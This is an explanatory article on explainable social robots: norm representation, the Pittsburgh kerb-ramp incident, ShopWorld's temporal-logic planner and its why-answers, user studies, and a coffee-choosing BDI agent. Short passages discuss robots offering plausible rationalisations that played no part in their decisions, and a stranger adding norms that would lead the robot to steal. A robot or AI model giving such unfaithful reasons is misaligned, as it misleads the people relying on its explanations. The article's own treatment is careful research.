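# Social robots that represent human norms and explain their decisions

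## What a robot needs to represent before it can give reasons

A social robot is a robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture or other social behaviour. Social robots work in healthcare, education, homes and public places. People tend to treat them much as they treat each other, expecting them to follow local rules of conduct and wanting to know why when they do something odd. Researchers in explainable robotics, which studies how robots can explain their own behaviour, have therefore tried to build robots that keep explicit records of their beliefs, their goals and the rules they must follow. The robots can then use these records to give reasons when asked. A robot involved in a 2019 incident in Pittsburgh had very few records of this kind.

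### The kerb ramp on Forbes Avenue

On 21 October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue. On the far side, a Starship Technologies delivery robot stood on the kerb cut, the short ramp between road and pavement. According to her account, published by the National Center on Disability and Journalism (NCDJ), the robot did not cross with the other pedestrians or move as the walk signal ran out. She was still in the road when the traffic light turned green, and she escaped by driving her chair up the kerb beside the ramp. In a passage quoted by the disability-rights lawyer Haben Girma (2020), she described this as a painful jolt that could have left her stuck halfway.

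The university paused its tests that day (The Pitt News, *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*, 2019). The robots returned on the Friday (Martines, *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus*). Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* quotes a report that testing resumed after Starship adjusted its software.

The robot had not malfunctioned. According to *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021), it was designed to wait at that spot until the crossing light changed. It had no representation of Ackerman's aim, which was to reach the ramp because she had no other easy way off the road. It also had no norm against blocking people, and she had no way to ask it to move or to ask why it would not. An answer alone would not have helped her much, since a robot that replied "I am waiting for the light" would still have left her in the traffic.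 The robot needed to act on the missing knowledge before it could give her a useful reason.

Designers might be able to fix these problems without representing norms in the robot. Starship's designers promised to change the robot's map so that it would no longer wait on kerb cuts, and that may well be enough for kerb cuts. Arnold and colleagues argue that if a robot has no concept of blocking someone, its designers can fix each new violation only after it happens. Their other example is Marty, a grocery-store robot that drew complaints during the Covid-19 pandemic for taking up space that shoppers needed to keep their distance. A Starship robot also held up Alisa Grishman, who uses a wheelchair, as Ackerman does. She told Government Technology, in *Access Concerns Take Robots Off Oakland Pa Sidewalks*, that she had sat behind one through three light cycles. Changing the map takes little work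 and suits a robot with one narrow job. It suits a household robot less well, because nobody can list in advance every spot where it might be in somebody's way.

### Norms, values, beliefs and plans

A norm is a shared expectation in a community that people must, may or must not do something in a given situation. The psychologist Bertram Malle, of Brown University, writes that a machine competent in norms would have to represent them as specific to a community and a context, represent them as graded in strength, and revise them from feedback (*Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*). For example, some households expect everyone to take their shoes off at the door, vacuuming is fine at noon but rude at midnight, and leaving a cup on the sofa is a smaller breach than leaving the gas on.

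A value is something people consider important, such as privacy or safety, and use to rank outcomes across many situations. A person who cares about privacy will want a home robot to knock, keep its camera off in the bedroom and not read a letter aloud in front of guests, even if nobody has written a rule about letters. A norm conflict is a situation in which every available action violates at least one norm. A robot faces one if it must never enter the bathroom while someone is inside, must always go to a person who calls for help, and hears a call for help from the bathroom.

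The other group of terms concerns the robot's own state. A belief is something the robot takes to be true (there are dirty cups on the table), a desire is something it wants (a clean kitchen), and an intention is something it has committed to doing (loading the dishwasher now). A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses its actions from explicit records of all three. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) define such a robot as M = ⟨S, B, G, Π⟩, where S is the set of all possible states of the surroundings, the objects, the robot and the user, B is the robot's current beliefs, G is its goals, and Π is a library of plans. They merge desires with goals because the robot in their scenarios adopts every desire as a goal at once. Each plan is a triple π = (τ, γ, β), where τ is the event that triggers the plan, γ is the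 condition that has to hold, and β is the body, a sequence of steps. When an event matches τ and the robot's beliefs entail γ (B ⊨ γ), the robot adopts the plan as an intention. A step can be an action or another plan, so intentions can nest.

In the running example, a user asks a robot to clear the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is nearer to the table, but it drives to the dishwasher and opens it without picking up the cups, which puzzles the user. It does this because it cannot open the dishwasher while holding things. In a BDI program, that fact is in the records from which the robot chose its next step, so the program can look up the reason instead of constructing one afterwards.

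A robot could have all of this and still have blocked Ackerman, because none of it requires modelling another person's mind. Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants and intends, including false beliefs. If a woman leaves her keys in a drawer and her flatmate later hangs them on a hook, a robot with a theory of mind will predict that she looks in the drawer, and can tell her the keys are on the hook.

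### How people explain one another's behaviour

Most designers of robots that explain their decisions start from the system people already use to give reasons. *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, by Thellman and de Graaf, describes Malle's account of this system. People distinguish intentional from unintentional behaviour. They explain unintentional behaviour with mere causes (he dropped the plate because it was wet). They explain intentional behaviour with reasons, which are the beliefs and desires in light of which the person acted (she poured the milk away because she thought it had gone off). They can also cite the causal history of those reasons (she grew up in a house where nobody kept food past its date) or an enabling factor that let the action succeed (she could reach the top shelf because she had a stool).

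A robot that gives reasons for what it does must be able to tell its deliberate actions from its accidents, which is hard. To someone across the room, a cup slipping from the robot's gripper looks much like a cup the robot released because it wrongly believed someone had told it to.

People who ask for a reason usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. "Why did you go to the dishwasher?", for example, means "why there rather than to the table?" Such questions are called contrastive, whether the alternative is stated or implied. Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), made this point familiar to computer scientists. Arnold and colleagues also take from Miller that good explanations select a few of the many causes, seldom rely on statistics, and are social, meaning that the speaker fits them to what the listener still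 needs to understand. The flatmate who ordered the cups cleared needs to hear only that the robot's hands were full, while one who has just walked in also needs to hear about the order.

Wang and colleagues tested some of this on 33 students, researchers and faculty members, who read up to six kitchen scenarios, each with a probably unexpected action by the robot. For every extra point of surprise on a five-point scale, the odds that a participant wanted an explanation rose by a factor of 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Participants then rated how useful they found six kinds of explanation, again out of five:

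| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key contextual factors behind the action | 4.38 |
| The same, plus a redundant further action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of its intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal only | 1.59 |
| The action only | 1.53 |

The sample is small and academic, and the participants read about a robot but did not interact with one. Still, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is very large, and it fits what the psychologists said about selection. A short explanation that names the deciding circumstance does better than a full list of the robot's beliefs, and much better than a restatement of the goal.

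### How people explain robots

All this matters more if people talk about machines in terms of belief and desire. Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued in 2017 that they would, because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect explanations in the same terms they use for human behaviour. In 2019 the two studied how people explain what robots do. According to Malle's summary, people explain robot behaviour by reasons, as they do with humans, but for robots they prefer belief reasons to desire reasons and ascribe mental states less directly.

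Kopecka and Such (2025) collected a larger set of explanations in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*. They showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three domestic robots: Toyota's HSR, a wheeled machine with a gripper; Nao, a small humanoid; or Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. Each participant read ten household actions and wrote down the explanation they would expect from the robot, which gave 1,800 answers. Answers referred to a mental capacity in 64% of cases for the HSR, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. These answers mostly cited perceiving, wanting or thinking. Only four cited a feeling, and two cited a choice between alternatives.

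Those percentages depend on a generous coding rule. Kopecka and Such count "The fridge was empty" as a reference to perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as a reference to desire, though neither sentence mentions a mind. A sceptic could say that the participants were only describing fridges and plants. Kopecka and Such reply that they set out to catch implicit attribution, and that people who decline to credit a robot with a mind when asked directly may still talk as if it had one. Answers that counted as references to a mind were only weakly linked to how human the robot looked (a rank correlation of 0.18, in an exploratory study that did not correct for multiple tests). For a designer, it matters more that participants mostly gave answers of this kind even about the least human-looking robot.

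People seem to treat autonomous cars similarly. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), participants rated explanations that named a purpose as better than counterfactual ones, and it made no difference to their ratings whether a person or a computer was driving. In the kitchen survey, however, explanations that gave only the goal did badly. The most likely reason for the difference is that the kitchen user had given the order and already knew the goal, whereas somebody watching a car change lanes does not know where it is going.

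The human vocabulary may also lead people to credit the robot with mental states it lacks. Thellman and de Graaf report an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a man trying to trick a Pepper robot by moving a ball from under one cup to another while it looked away. Nineteen per cent attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the man was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf think robots arguably do not form such beliefs about other minds. The misreading carried over into a later bargaining task, in which the same participants were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot.

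### Three demands on a robot's account

If people will hear a robot's words as a report of its beliefs, aims and rules, the robot should have beliefs, aims and rules to report. Arnold and colleagues take roughly this position, holding that an explanation of a robot's action may have to address its causes, its purpose and the norms that bear on it.

To meet the causal demand, an explanation must accurately describe the processes in the robot that led to the action and the picture of the world on which it acted. An old example from the philosophy of science illustrates this. Given the angle of the sun, one can work out the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height, because the pole causes the shadow. Similarly, an observer may learn to predict a robot's behaviour from its inputs without knowing what in its design produces that behaviour.

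A person who asks for a purposive explanation wants to know what the robot was trying to do, and so what it will probably do next. A person who learns that the robot went to the corner to find a ball can infer that it would have gone to the opposite corner if the ball had been there. For a single shared task, being able to predict the robot may matter more than having an explanation, but knowing its purpose helps when the situation changes.

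A normative explanation must state which norms the robot took into account and why it kept or broke them. Suppose a robot with a low battery stands still because a child is blocking its charging station. If its explanation doesn't mention the child, an onlooker sees only that the robot has failed to recharge.

The Pittsburgh robot could in principle have met two of these. It was standing there because its program made it wait for the signal, and it was waiting to cross and deliver food. No rule about blocking people had entered into the decision, so it had none to cite as a normative reason.

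### Explanation, justification and rationalisation

An explanation is an account of why an action occurred. A justification is an account meant to show that an action was acceptable by citing the norms or values it upheld. A rationalisation is a plausible reason, given afterwards, that played no part in the decision.

A robot's answer can be an explanation, a justification or a rationalisation, and the wording alone does not show which. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner stops at nine in the evening and, when its owner asks why, answers, "The baby is asleep." If the robot has a rule about noise near sleeping children, and that rule stopped it, the answer is a faithful explanation, meaning that the stated reasons produced the action. If the owner had complained about the dirty floor and the robot gave the same answer to show that stopping was right, the answer is also a justification, and still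 faithful. But if the robot stopped because its battery was low, and a programmer had simply attached an agreeable sentence to that event, the answer is a rationalisation. The owner will find this out on the first evening when the battery is full and the robot keeps vacuuming while the baby sleeps.

This is why Arnold and colleagues call it crass and manipulative for a robot to cite norms that do not guide it. They argue that people use an explanation to learn what the system does under which conditions, and plan around that. An owner who hears about the baby expects the robot to be quiet tomorrow too. If the norm has no role in the robot's design, the explanation gives no basis for predicting tomorrow's behaviour and affects only the owner's attitude. They accept that an idiom such as "I'm sorry" may be harmless. They are warier of "I'm just trying to help" from a system with no representation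 of helping, and they want it to be clear whether such a phrase describes the designer's purpose or something the robot itself consults.

They also distinguish the normative demand from a demand for justification, though their abstract blurs the distinction by calling the normative demand "justificatory". For them, citing a norm is meant to describe accurately why the action occurred, not to clear the robot or its designers of blame.

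Listeners can't easily check any of this, because they can judge only whether a reason sounds right. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) studied phantom costs, the hidden drawbacks people suspect behind a puzzling offer. They found that people suspected such costs when a robot's explanation was both insufficient and implausible. A plausible but false explanation would presumably reassure people just as well. The usefulness scores from the kitchen and the quality ratings for the cars have the same limit, because they measure what people like to hear. A designer who tuned a robot on such ratings alone could end up with one that fluently gives reasons other than those it acted on. The problem is worse for robots run by language models, which can produce a fitting reason for almost anything.

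### Explaining in the time available

An engineer with enough time could work out from the logs why a robot acted as it did, but a bystander needs an explanation immediately. Ackerman, for example, had only the last seconds of a walk signal. Arnold and colleagues describe a distressed onlooker near Los Angeles who pushed the buttons on a patrol robot, hoping to reach the police while two people fought nearby. The buttons did not call the police, and the robot continued along its route, advising people not to litter. If it had immediately said what it was for and what it could not do, the onlooker would at least have known to seek help elsewhere.

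Hurry also makes it easy to fall back on a stock phrase, but the researchers insist that people in a hurry are still owed the truth. So the robot needs its reasons in a form that it can retrieve quickly and shorten to what the listener needs. The researchers' own attempt at this is a simulated shopping robot that works from norms written in formal logic. A robot also has to use its computing time sensibly, because people don't want an explanation of every swerve in a corridor.

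Wang and colleagues propose a simple rule for deciding when a robot should explain an action. For each action a, the robot keeps a set N(a) of the actions that its user expects to follow. If its next action is not in the set, the robot explains that action and adds it to the set, so that it does not explain the same step twice. The robot can keep separate sets for each user. The rule would work well for the dishwasher, but it would not have prompted an explanation on Forbes Avenue, because anyone would expect a robot to stop at the kerb and then wait for the light. The problem there came from who was in the road, and the rule considers only the robot's own sequence of actions.

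## A shopping robot that answers why-questions from written norms

Daniel Kasenberg, Matthias Scheutz and others at Tufts University developed the simulated shopping robot that Arnold and colleagues present as a step towards timely explanations. A planner chooses the robot's actions using its written norms, and the same planner works out the answer when somebody asks why the robot did something.

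*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot in a simplified shop called ShopWorld. Its user has sent it to buy a pair of glasses and a watch, but it has money for only one of them. It could pick up the other and walk out without paying. The robot has a rule to bring back as many things as it can and a stronger rule against stealing, and these norms conflict. The researchers chose the shop because it is simple and do not claim it is realistic.

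### Two rules in temporal logic

The robot's rules use linear temporal logic, which adds four time operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if ... then" (→).

| Operator | Meaning | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ ("always") | φ is true now and at every later step | G ¬gasLeftOn: never leave the gas on |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ is true now or at some later step | F dishesClean: get the dishes clean at some point |
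| X φ ("next") | φ is true at the next step | X doorShut: have the door shut one step from now |
| φ U ψ ("until") | φ stays true until ψ becomes true, and ψ does become true | outside U invited: stay outside until somebody invites you in |

Kasenberg and his co-authors extended this logic into what they call violation enumeration language (VEL). In VEL a statement can be about particular objects, as in holding(watch), or about some or all of them. It can also contain a "costly" variable, which tells the planner to count violations object by object. The two rules are:

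- Anti-theft rule: ⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
- Shopping rule: ⟨o⟩. F (leave ∧ holding(o))

In words, the robot must never leave while holding an object it has not bought, and for each object, it should at some point leave while holding that object. The ⟨o⟩ at the front marks o as the costly variable, so a rule's violation cost is the number of objects for which its formula fails. Without this count, failing to get one object would violate the shopping rule as much as failing to get both, and a robot that couldn't afford both would have no reason to buy one.

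Designers more often specify a robot's aims with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. Arnold and colleagues prefer temporal logic partly because a person can read a formula, see that it is wrong and correct it. Temporal logic can also express rules about the order of events, such as knocking before entering. A reward that depends only on the current state can't distinguish a robot that knocked first from one that didn't, unless a programmer adds "has knocked" to the state.

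### Buying one object, or stealing the other

Each rule has a priority, which is a whole number, and a weight. The planner compares two plans on the highest-priority rules first and uses lower ones only to break a tie, so no number of lower-priority violations can justify a higher-priority one. As Arnold and colleagues put it, nobody would kill a party guest to avoid forgetting the guest's name, however many times they might forget it. Among rules of equal priority, the planner multiplies each violation cost by the rule's weight and minimises the sum, so the weights determine how violations of different rules trade off against each other.

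The main options compare as follows, where w_theft is the weight of the anti-theft rule and w_shop is the weight of the shopping rule.

| Plan | Objects stolen | Objects not brought back | Total cost if priorities are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 × w_shop |
| Buy one, leave the other | 0 | 1 | w_shop |
| Buy one, steal the other | 1 | 0 | w_theft |

In ShopWorld, the anti-theft rule has priority 1 and the shopping rule has priority 0. The planner therefore rejects the plan that includes a theft. Of the remaining two, it chooses the one that leaves fewer objects behind, so the robot buys one object and exits.

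If the priorities were equal, buying one object would still beat leaving with nothing, and the choice would be between a cost of w_shop and a cost of w_theft. The robot would steal exactly when w_theft was the lower of the two. If they were the same, it would have no reason to prefer either plan. The published example gives both rules a weight of 1, so only the priority rules out the theft. (None of this matters if the robot has enough money for both objects, because it can then keep both rules.)

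Instead of using priorities, a designer could give the norm against theft a weight larger than the combined weights of all the norms below it. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, find this cumbersome, especially when nobody knows in advance how many objects there will be. Weights are also easy to get wrong. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, describe a program that schedules hospital nurses by adding up penalty points. A shift that is one nurse short adds 6 points, and an unmet nurse preference adds 3. The program would therefore leave a shift one nurse short if that let it satisfy three more preferences, which a hospital may not want.

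Strict priorities have the opposite fault. A robot with this anti-theft rule would leave a whole prescription behind rather than take one unpaid paper bag. The scheme can represent norms of different strength, as Malle asks, but someone has to choose the numbers, and in ShopWorld the designers set them by hand.

### From rules to a plan

The planner uses a model of the shop called a Markov decision process, which lists the shop's possible states, the robot's possible actions (pick up, put down, buy, leave) and the state each action leads to. The model on its own doesn't record whether the robot has followed its rules, so the program turns each rule into a finite-state machine, which reads the states in order and tracks one fact about them. The machine that applies the anti-theft rule to the watch starts at "no theft so far" and switches permanently to "theft" if the robot is ever outside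 with a watch it hasn't bought. The machine that applies the shopping rule to the watch switches from "not yet" to "done" when the robot leaves with the watch.

The program then combines the model with the machines, so that each state consists of a state of the shop plus the current state of every machine. Each combined state therefore holds all the history needed to apply the rules. When a machine records a success, the robot gains a point under that rule, and when it records a violation, the robot loses one. The program keeps the points for each rule separate so that it can compare plans by priority and weight. It solves the combined model by value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values settle. The robot then takes the best action in each state. In the published example, it picks up the glasses,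 buys them and leaves.

The method accepts only rules whose violation or fulfilment can be established after a finite number of steps. This excludes a duty to keep returning to check on a patient forever, since no finite record could prove that the robot had kept or broken it. Kasenberg and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because they deal mostly with tasks that end.

A more serious problem is the number of objects, because each one needs its own pair of machines and the possible combinations of machine states multiply. Two objects need four machines, with at most 16 combinations. With twenty objects, the forty machines have about a trillion combinations, not counting the states of the shop, although many of these could never occur. According to the 2020 paper, running time grows exponentially with the number of rules. On a conference poster with the same title, Kasenberg, Thielstrom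 and Scheutz call the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains".

### Three kinds of answer to "why?"

A user can ask "why ψ?", where ψ is any statement in VEL about what the robot did, except statements with costly variables. The question can be about a single action or the whole trip. The program handles it in up to three steps.

The robot first checks whether ψ, the premise of the question, is true. It answers "Why didn't you buy anything?" with "I bought the glasses" because that premise is false.

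If ψ is true, the program looks for any plan that would have made it false. It plans again with "not ψ" as the only rule, so even theft is allowed. If it finds no such plan, the robot reports that the alternative was impossible, which is how it answers "Why didn't you buy everything?" This answer is correct but not very helpful. Like the participants in the kitchen survey, an owner would want to hear the deciding circumstance, here that the money ran out. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that the program does not try to identify what in the shop made the alternative impossible.

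If there is an alternative, the program puts "not ψ" back among the robot's ordinary rules, with priority over all of them, and plans again. This produces a counterfactual plan, the best the robot could have done by its own rules if ψ had been false. The program then compares the violations in this plan with those in the robot's actual plan. When a user asks why the robot did not leave while holding everything, it replies that it could have done so "but that would have broken more important rules". If the user asks how, the robot says it would have picked up both objects, bought the watch and left. If the user asks which rules it would have broken, it says it would have left with glasses it had not bought. Asked how that would have been worse, the robot says that leaving with the unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

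This counterfactual is slightly odd because the robot buys the watch and steals the glasses, when it actually bought the glasses. Most people would probably imagine it still buying the glasses and stealing the watch. The two versions break the rules equally badly, and the program ranks plans by the rules regardless of how closely they resemble what happened, so it may return either.

Sometimes the counterfactual plan is as good as the real one. When a user asks "Why did you buy the glasses?", the robot says that it could have avoided buying them and "that would not have broken more important rules". It would have bought the watch instead. The robot thus admits that its choice was arbitrary, whereas a system tuned to please might have made up a reason for preferring the glasses.

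For every violation, the program also stores the smallest set of facts that proves it. For the imagined theft, the facts are that the robot has left, is holding the glasses and has not bought them at the third step. The dialogue system does not yet use these proofs, but a user who doubted an answer could in principle ask for one.

Other researchers use much the same method. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) describes it in general terms. The system turns the question into a constraint, adds the constraint to the planning model, and uses the new solution as the plan for comparison.

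### Changing the rules by talking to the robot

Users can also change the norms in conversation, as Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) show in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*. "You must not leave the store" adds a norm and "You may leave the store" removes it. A user who only wants to see a norm's effect can say, "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything." The robot plans without the shopping rule. If the user asks what it would have done, it answers, "I would have left the store", and adds that it would not have broken any rules. If the user says "Make it so", the robot actually changes the norm.

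This is a good way to learn what a rule contributes, but it is risky because new norms automatically take priority over old ones. If a stranger told the robot that it must leave the store while holding everything, that demand would outrank the anti-theft rule, and the robot would probably steal. Kasenberg and colleagues worry about malicious users and suggest letting only trusted people remove norms, or making some moral norms impossible to remove. Those safeguards would also have to cover adding norms.

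Changing the rules after the robot has acted also makes it unclear which rules it broke. In one of the published dialogues, a user forbids the robot to leave the store after it has already left. The user then asks which rules it broke, and the robot includes its departure in the list. Leaving does violate the current rule, but that rule did not exist when the robot left. If the program answered a later why-question using the amended rules, the answer would be a rationalisation. Saving a dated copy of the norms with each plan would prevent this.

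### The study with 89 participants

Kasenberg and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had usable data from 89. Each participant read five written dialogues between a person and the robot, all in the same one of three versions. One group read the system's real output. A second group read answers with the same content but with the formulas barely translated, such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". The third group read short verdicts that the researchers had written by hand, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules", which did not explain what the alternative was.

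After each dialogue, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, understood how it made decisions, and trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way. The effect size in the table is the share of the variation in ratings associated with the version participants had read.

| Rating | Overall test, F(2, 86) | Effect size | Real output against raw formulas | Real output against bare verdicts |
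|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | 14.26 (p < .001) | .25 | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| Understanding of decisions | 16.82 (p < .001) | .28 | p < .001 | p = .001 |
| Trust | 5.70 (p = .005) | .12 | p = .004 | p = .060 |

The real output scored better than either baseline on intelligibility and understanding. It also scored clearly better than the raw formulas on trust, but its advantage over the bare verdicts was not statistically significant at the usual .05 level. Kasenberg and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that the study confirmed their hypotheses, including that people would trust the system more than both baselines. A year later, they more carefully reported an advantage in trust over one baseline.

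They also warned in the 2020 paper against reading the study as support for the explanation algorithm itself, because the versions differed mainly in how they put the explanations into English. That seems right, since people could be expected to prefer a readable sentence to a half-translated formula. The second rating also measured only whether people felt they understood the robot's decisions. A better test would have been to ask them to predict what the robot would do with enough money for both objects, or with none.

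### Whether the answers are faithful

Arnold and colleagues claim that the robot's answers reflect how it really decides. The planner only minimises violations of the rules. So if the robot acted in a way that made ψ true, either every alternative was worse by those rules, or some alternative was equally good and the choice was arbitrary. The robot states which was the case in its answer.

The program builds the counterfactual plan only after somebody asks, but this is weaker evidence of rationalisation than it looks. The robot did not consider that plan separately when it decided, but its original calculation had already established that no available plan was better than the one it chose. The later comparison uses the same rules and the same model of the shop. If a designer lowered the priority of the anti-theft rule, the robot's behaviour and its explanation would change together, whereas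 a stock sentence about honesty would stay the same even if the robot stole.

The argument depends on several assumptions, most of which the researchers list. The environment has to be deterministic, meaning each action always has the same result. The planner can handle chance, and Kasenberg and Scheutz had already planned with conflicting norms under uncertainty in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017). But the explanations can't handle chance, because they compare one real course of events with one imagined one. If the shop's card reader sometimes fails, each plan has a range of possible outcomes, and a robot that chose the best plan may still break a rule through bad luck. The researchers say it is unclear how a robot should explain that.

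The robot must also know everything relevant about the shop. If it misread the price of the watch and wrongly concluded that it could afford only one object, it would falsely tell its owner that buying everything was impossible, even though the explanation matched its calculation. ShopWorld robots cannot say that they are unsure. They also cannot say that they should have acted differently, because the program assumes that whatever they did was the best plan available.

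Even under these assumptions, the robot's wording is slightly inaccurate. When asked for its rules, the robot says "I must leave the store while holding everything," but the actual rule is to leave with as many objects as possible. Kasenberg and colleagues simplified the wording on purpose to keep the sentences short, but a listener who took it literally could think that buying only one object does nothing to satisfy the rule.

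The dialogue system also handles a much narrower range of norms than the planner does. It accepts norms with a single "always" or "eventually" applied to statements joined by "and", with "not" where needed. It has no "until", so a user could not tell the robot to wait outside until somebody answers the door, though the planner could follow that norm if a programmer wrote it in. Users have to keep to set phrases. The robot has no model of what its listener already knows, and it explains itself only when asked.

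The work has also stayed in simulation. The team connected the planner to DIARC, a software architecture for controlling robots, but the shop is still simulated, and the study's participants only read text. On a real street, the hardest part would be establishing the facts that the norms mention. For the robot on Forbes Avenue, one could write a norm against blocking people as ⟨p⟩. G ¬(onRamp ∧ needsRamp(p)), where p stands for a person. This norm is quick to write, but the robot would still have to recognise from its cameras that a woman in the road needed the ramp, whereas in ShopWorld the simulator supplies the truth of every statement.

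### Attempts to relax the assumptions

Research from 2025 and 2026 has loosened several of these restrictions, usually one or two at a time. The nurse scheduler has twenty policies and far more possible plans than ShopWorld. A manager can ask why a nurse did or did not get a certain shift. The program then forces the opposite assignment, solves the schedule again and reports which policies the new schedule violates. For one question the search would not finish, so Merhout and Inclezan stop it once five seconds pass without a new schedule and use the latest one found. The explanation still says that "all possible schedules would violate policies", which an unfinished search cannot show, and then notes that other schedules may violate different policies. Of the 12 people who read this explanation in a survey, five wanted more information. A robot that has to answer a bystander in seconds would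 run the same risk of claiming more than it had computed.

Physical movement adds another difficulty, because a robot can vary how long it does something as well as what it does. If a user asks why it took one action and not another, there are finitely many alternatives to plan and compare, but if the user asks why it moved for eight seconds, there are infinitely many other possible durations. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) therefore proposes separate techniques for questions about duration.

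*EvoPlan* (2026) drops the assumptions that the world is fully known and that somebody has written the norms down. A user might tell the robot to drive to the cafeteria without mentioning red lights or personal space. The system estimates such unstated norms from the logs of earlier robot journeys, monitors the robot's movements against them and replans when it detects a failure. The logs don't label which journeys broke a norm, so if the earlier robots had habitually waited on kerb ramps, a system that learned from them could treat that as normal behaviour.

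In *Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model*, Wang, Ike and colleagues (2025) focus on crowded spaces. They write social norms as logical statements and have a language model reason through them in steps, and they report fewer norm violations, especially in crowds. ShopWorld has the advantage that its planner minimises violations and is bound by its formulas, while a language model given formulas as guidance may not follow them at every step.

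Most progress has been on the narrow grammar, because language models can now translate a much wider range of sentences into temporal logic. *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which a robot must call a support robot right after visiting a certain production line, and only then. The resulting formula uses the "next" operator, which ShopWorld's dialogue system could not accept. Users of the 2025 system can also ask the robot what it has done and what it intends to do.

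In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) measured how often such translations are correct. They counted a formula as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended one. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly translated 97.2% of commands for a mine rover, 91.0% of commands for a robot that visits places and handles objects, and 74.0% of sentences that needed more complicated, nested formulas. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower on all three tests.

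Both models run in remote data centres, which is a problem for a robot with a poor connection. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier that writes no text. For simple commands, it answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the command names a place to avoid and which one, and a program builds the formula from the answers. For nested formulas, it picks the symbols level by level. It scored 95.4%, 80.0% and 66.3% on the same three tests. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, it took about a second per simple command and over seven seconds per nested one.

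All these sentences were commands or test sentences, and social norms may be harder to translate because people state them vaguely and leave out the exceptions. Errors would also matter more, because a robot that misunderstands a norm will keep applying the wrong one and citing it whenever somebody asks why, while a misunderstood errand only sends it to the wrong place once. ShopWorld has a partial safeguard. An owner can ask "What rules do you follow?" and fixed procedures translate the stored formula back into English, without a language model that might hide the mistake. But those procedures can express only simple formulas, and the translators make most of their mistakes on nested ones.

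## A coffee-fetching agent that explains itself by beliefs, desires and values

Many everyday choices break no rule, so a robot that explains itself only by its norms can say little about them. The ShopWorld robot could only say that buying the glasses rather than the watch was arbitrary. A person would probably have preferred one of them. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues describe a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent that can give such a preference as its reason.

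In the example, Jo is an academic visiting another university who can get coffee in three places. A kitchen machine makes a free "coffee-like substance" but requires a staff card. Jo's colleague Ann has a pod machine in her office that makes nice coffee. A shop a few buildings away sells good coffee. The agent is a program that makes Jo's choice and then answers questions about it in text, so no robot fetches the coffee.

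### The goal tree

The agent's plans form a goal tree, with the goal of getting coffee at the top and single actions, such as walking to the shop, at the ends of the branches. An OR node lists options, and the agent picks one. A SEQ node lists steps to carry out in order, and an AND node lists steps that can be done in any order. The top goal is an OR node with three options, each a SEQ node.

| Option | Condition | Steps | Quality | Cost | Distance |
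|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Get a card, go to the kitchen, get coffee | Bad | None | From Jo to the kitchen |
| Office | Ann is in her office | Go to the office, get a pod, get coffee | Good | None | From Jo to the office |
| Shop | Jo has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee | Very good | High | From Jo to the shop |

Getting a card is another OR node, because Jo can use his own card or a colleague's. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and may have post-conditions, which hold afterwards. For example, getting coffee in the kitchen requires having a card and being in the kitchen, and being in the kitchen is a post-condition of walking there.

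### Valuings

In Malle's account of how people explain their actions, valuings are a third kind of reason, alongside beliefs and desires. A valuing directly shows whether the person likes or dislikes an action or its result. For example, someone who says they went for a walk because they like snow is citing a valuing.

A valuing is more specific than a value such as social good. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues treat valuings as properties of a particular option, such as being fast or cheap. A preference compares two or more options by their valuings. In the coffee tree, the valuings are the quality, cost and distance in the last three columns.

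The agent first discards any option whose condition it believes to be false. It then ranks the rest by Jo's preferences, which put quality first, money second and distance third. If Ann is out, only the kitchen and the shop remain, and the agent chooses the shop because its coffee is better.

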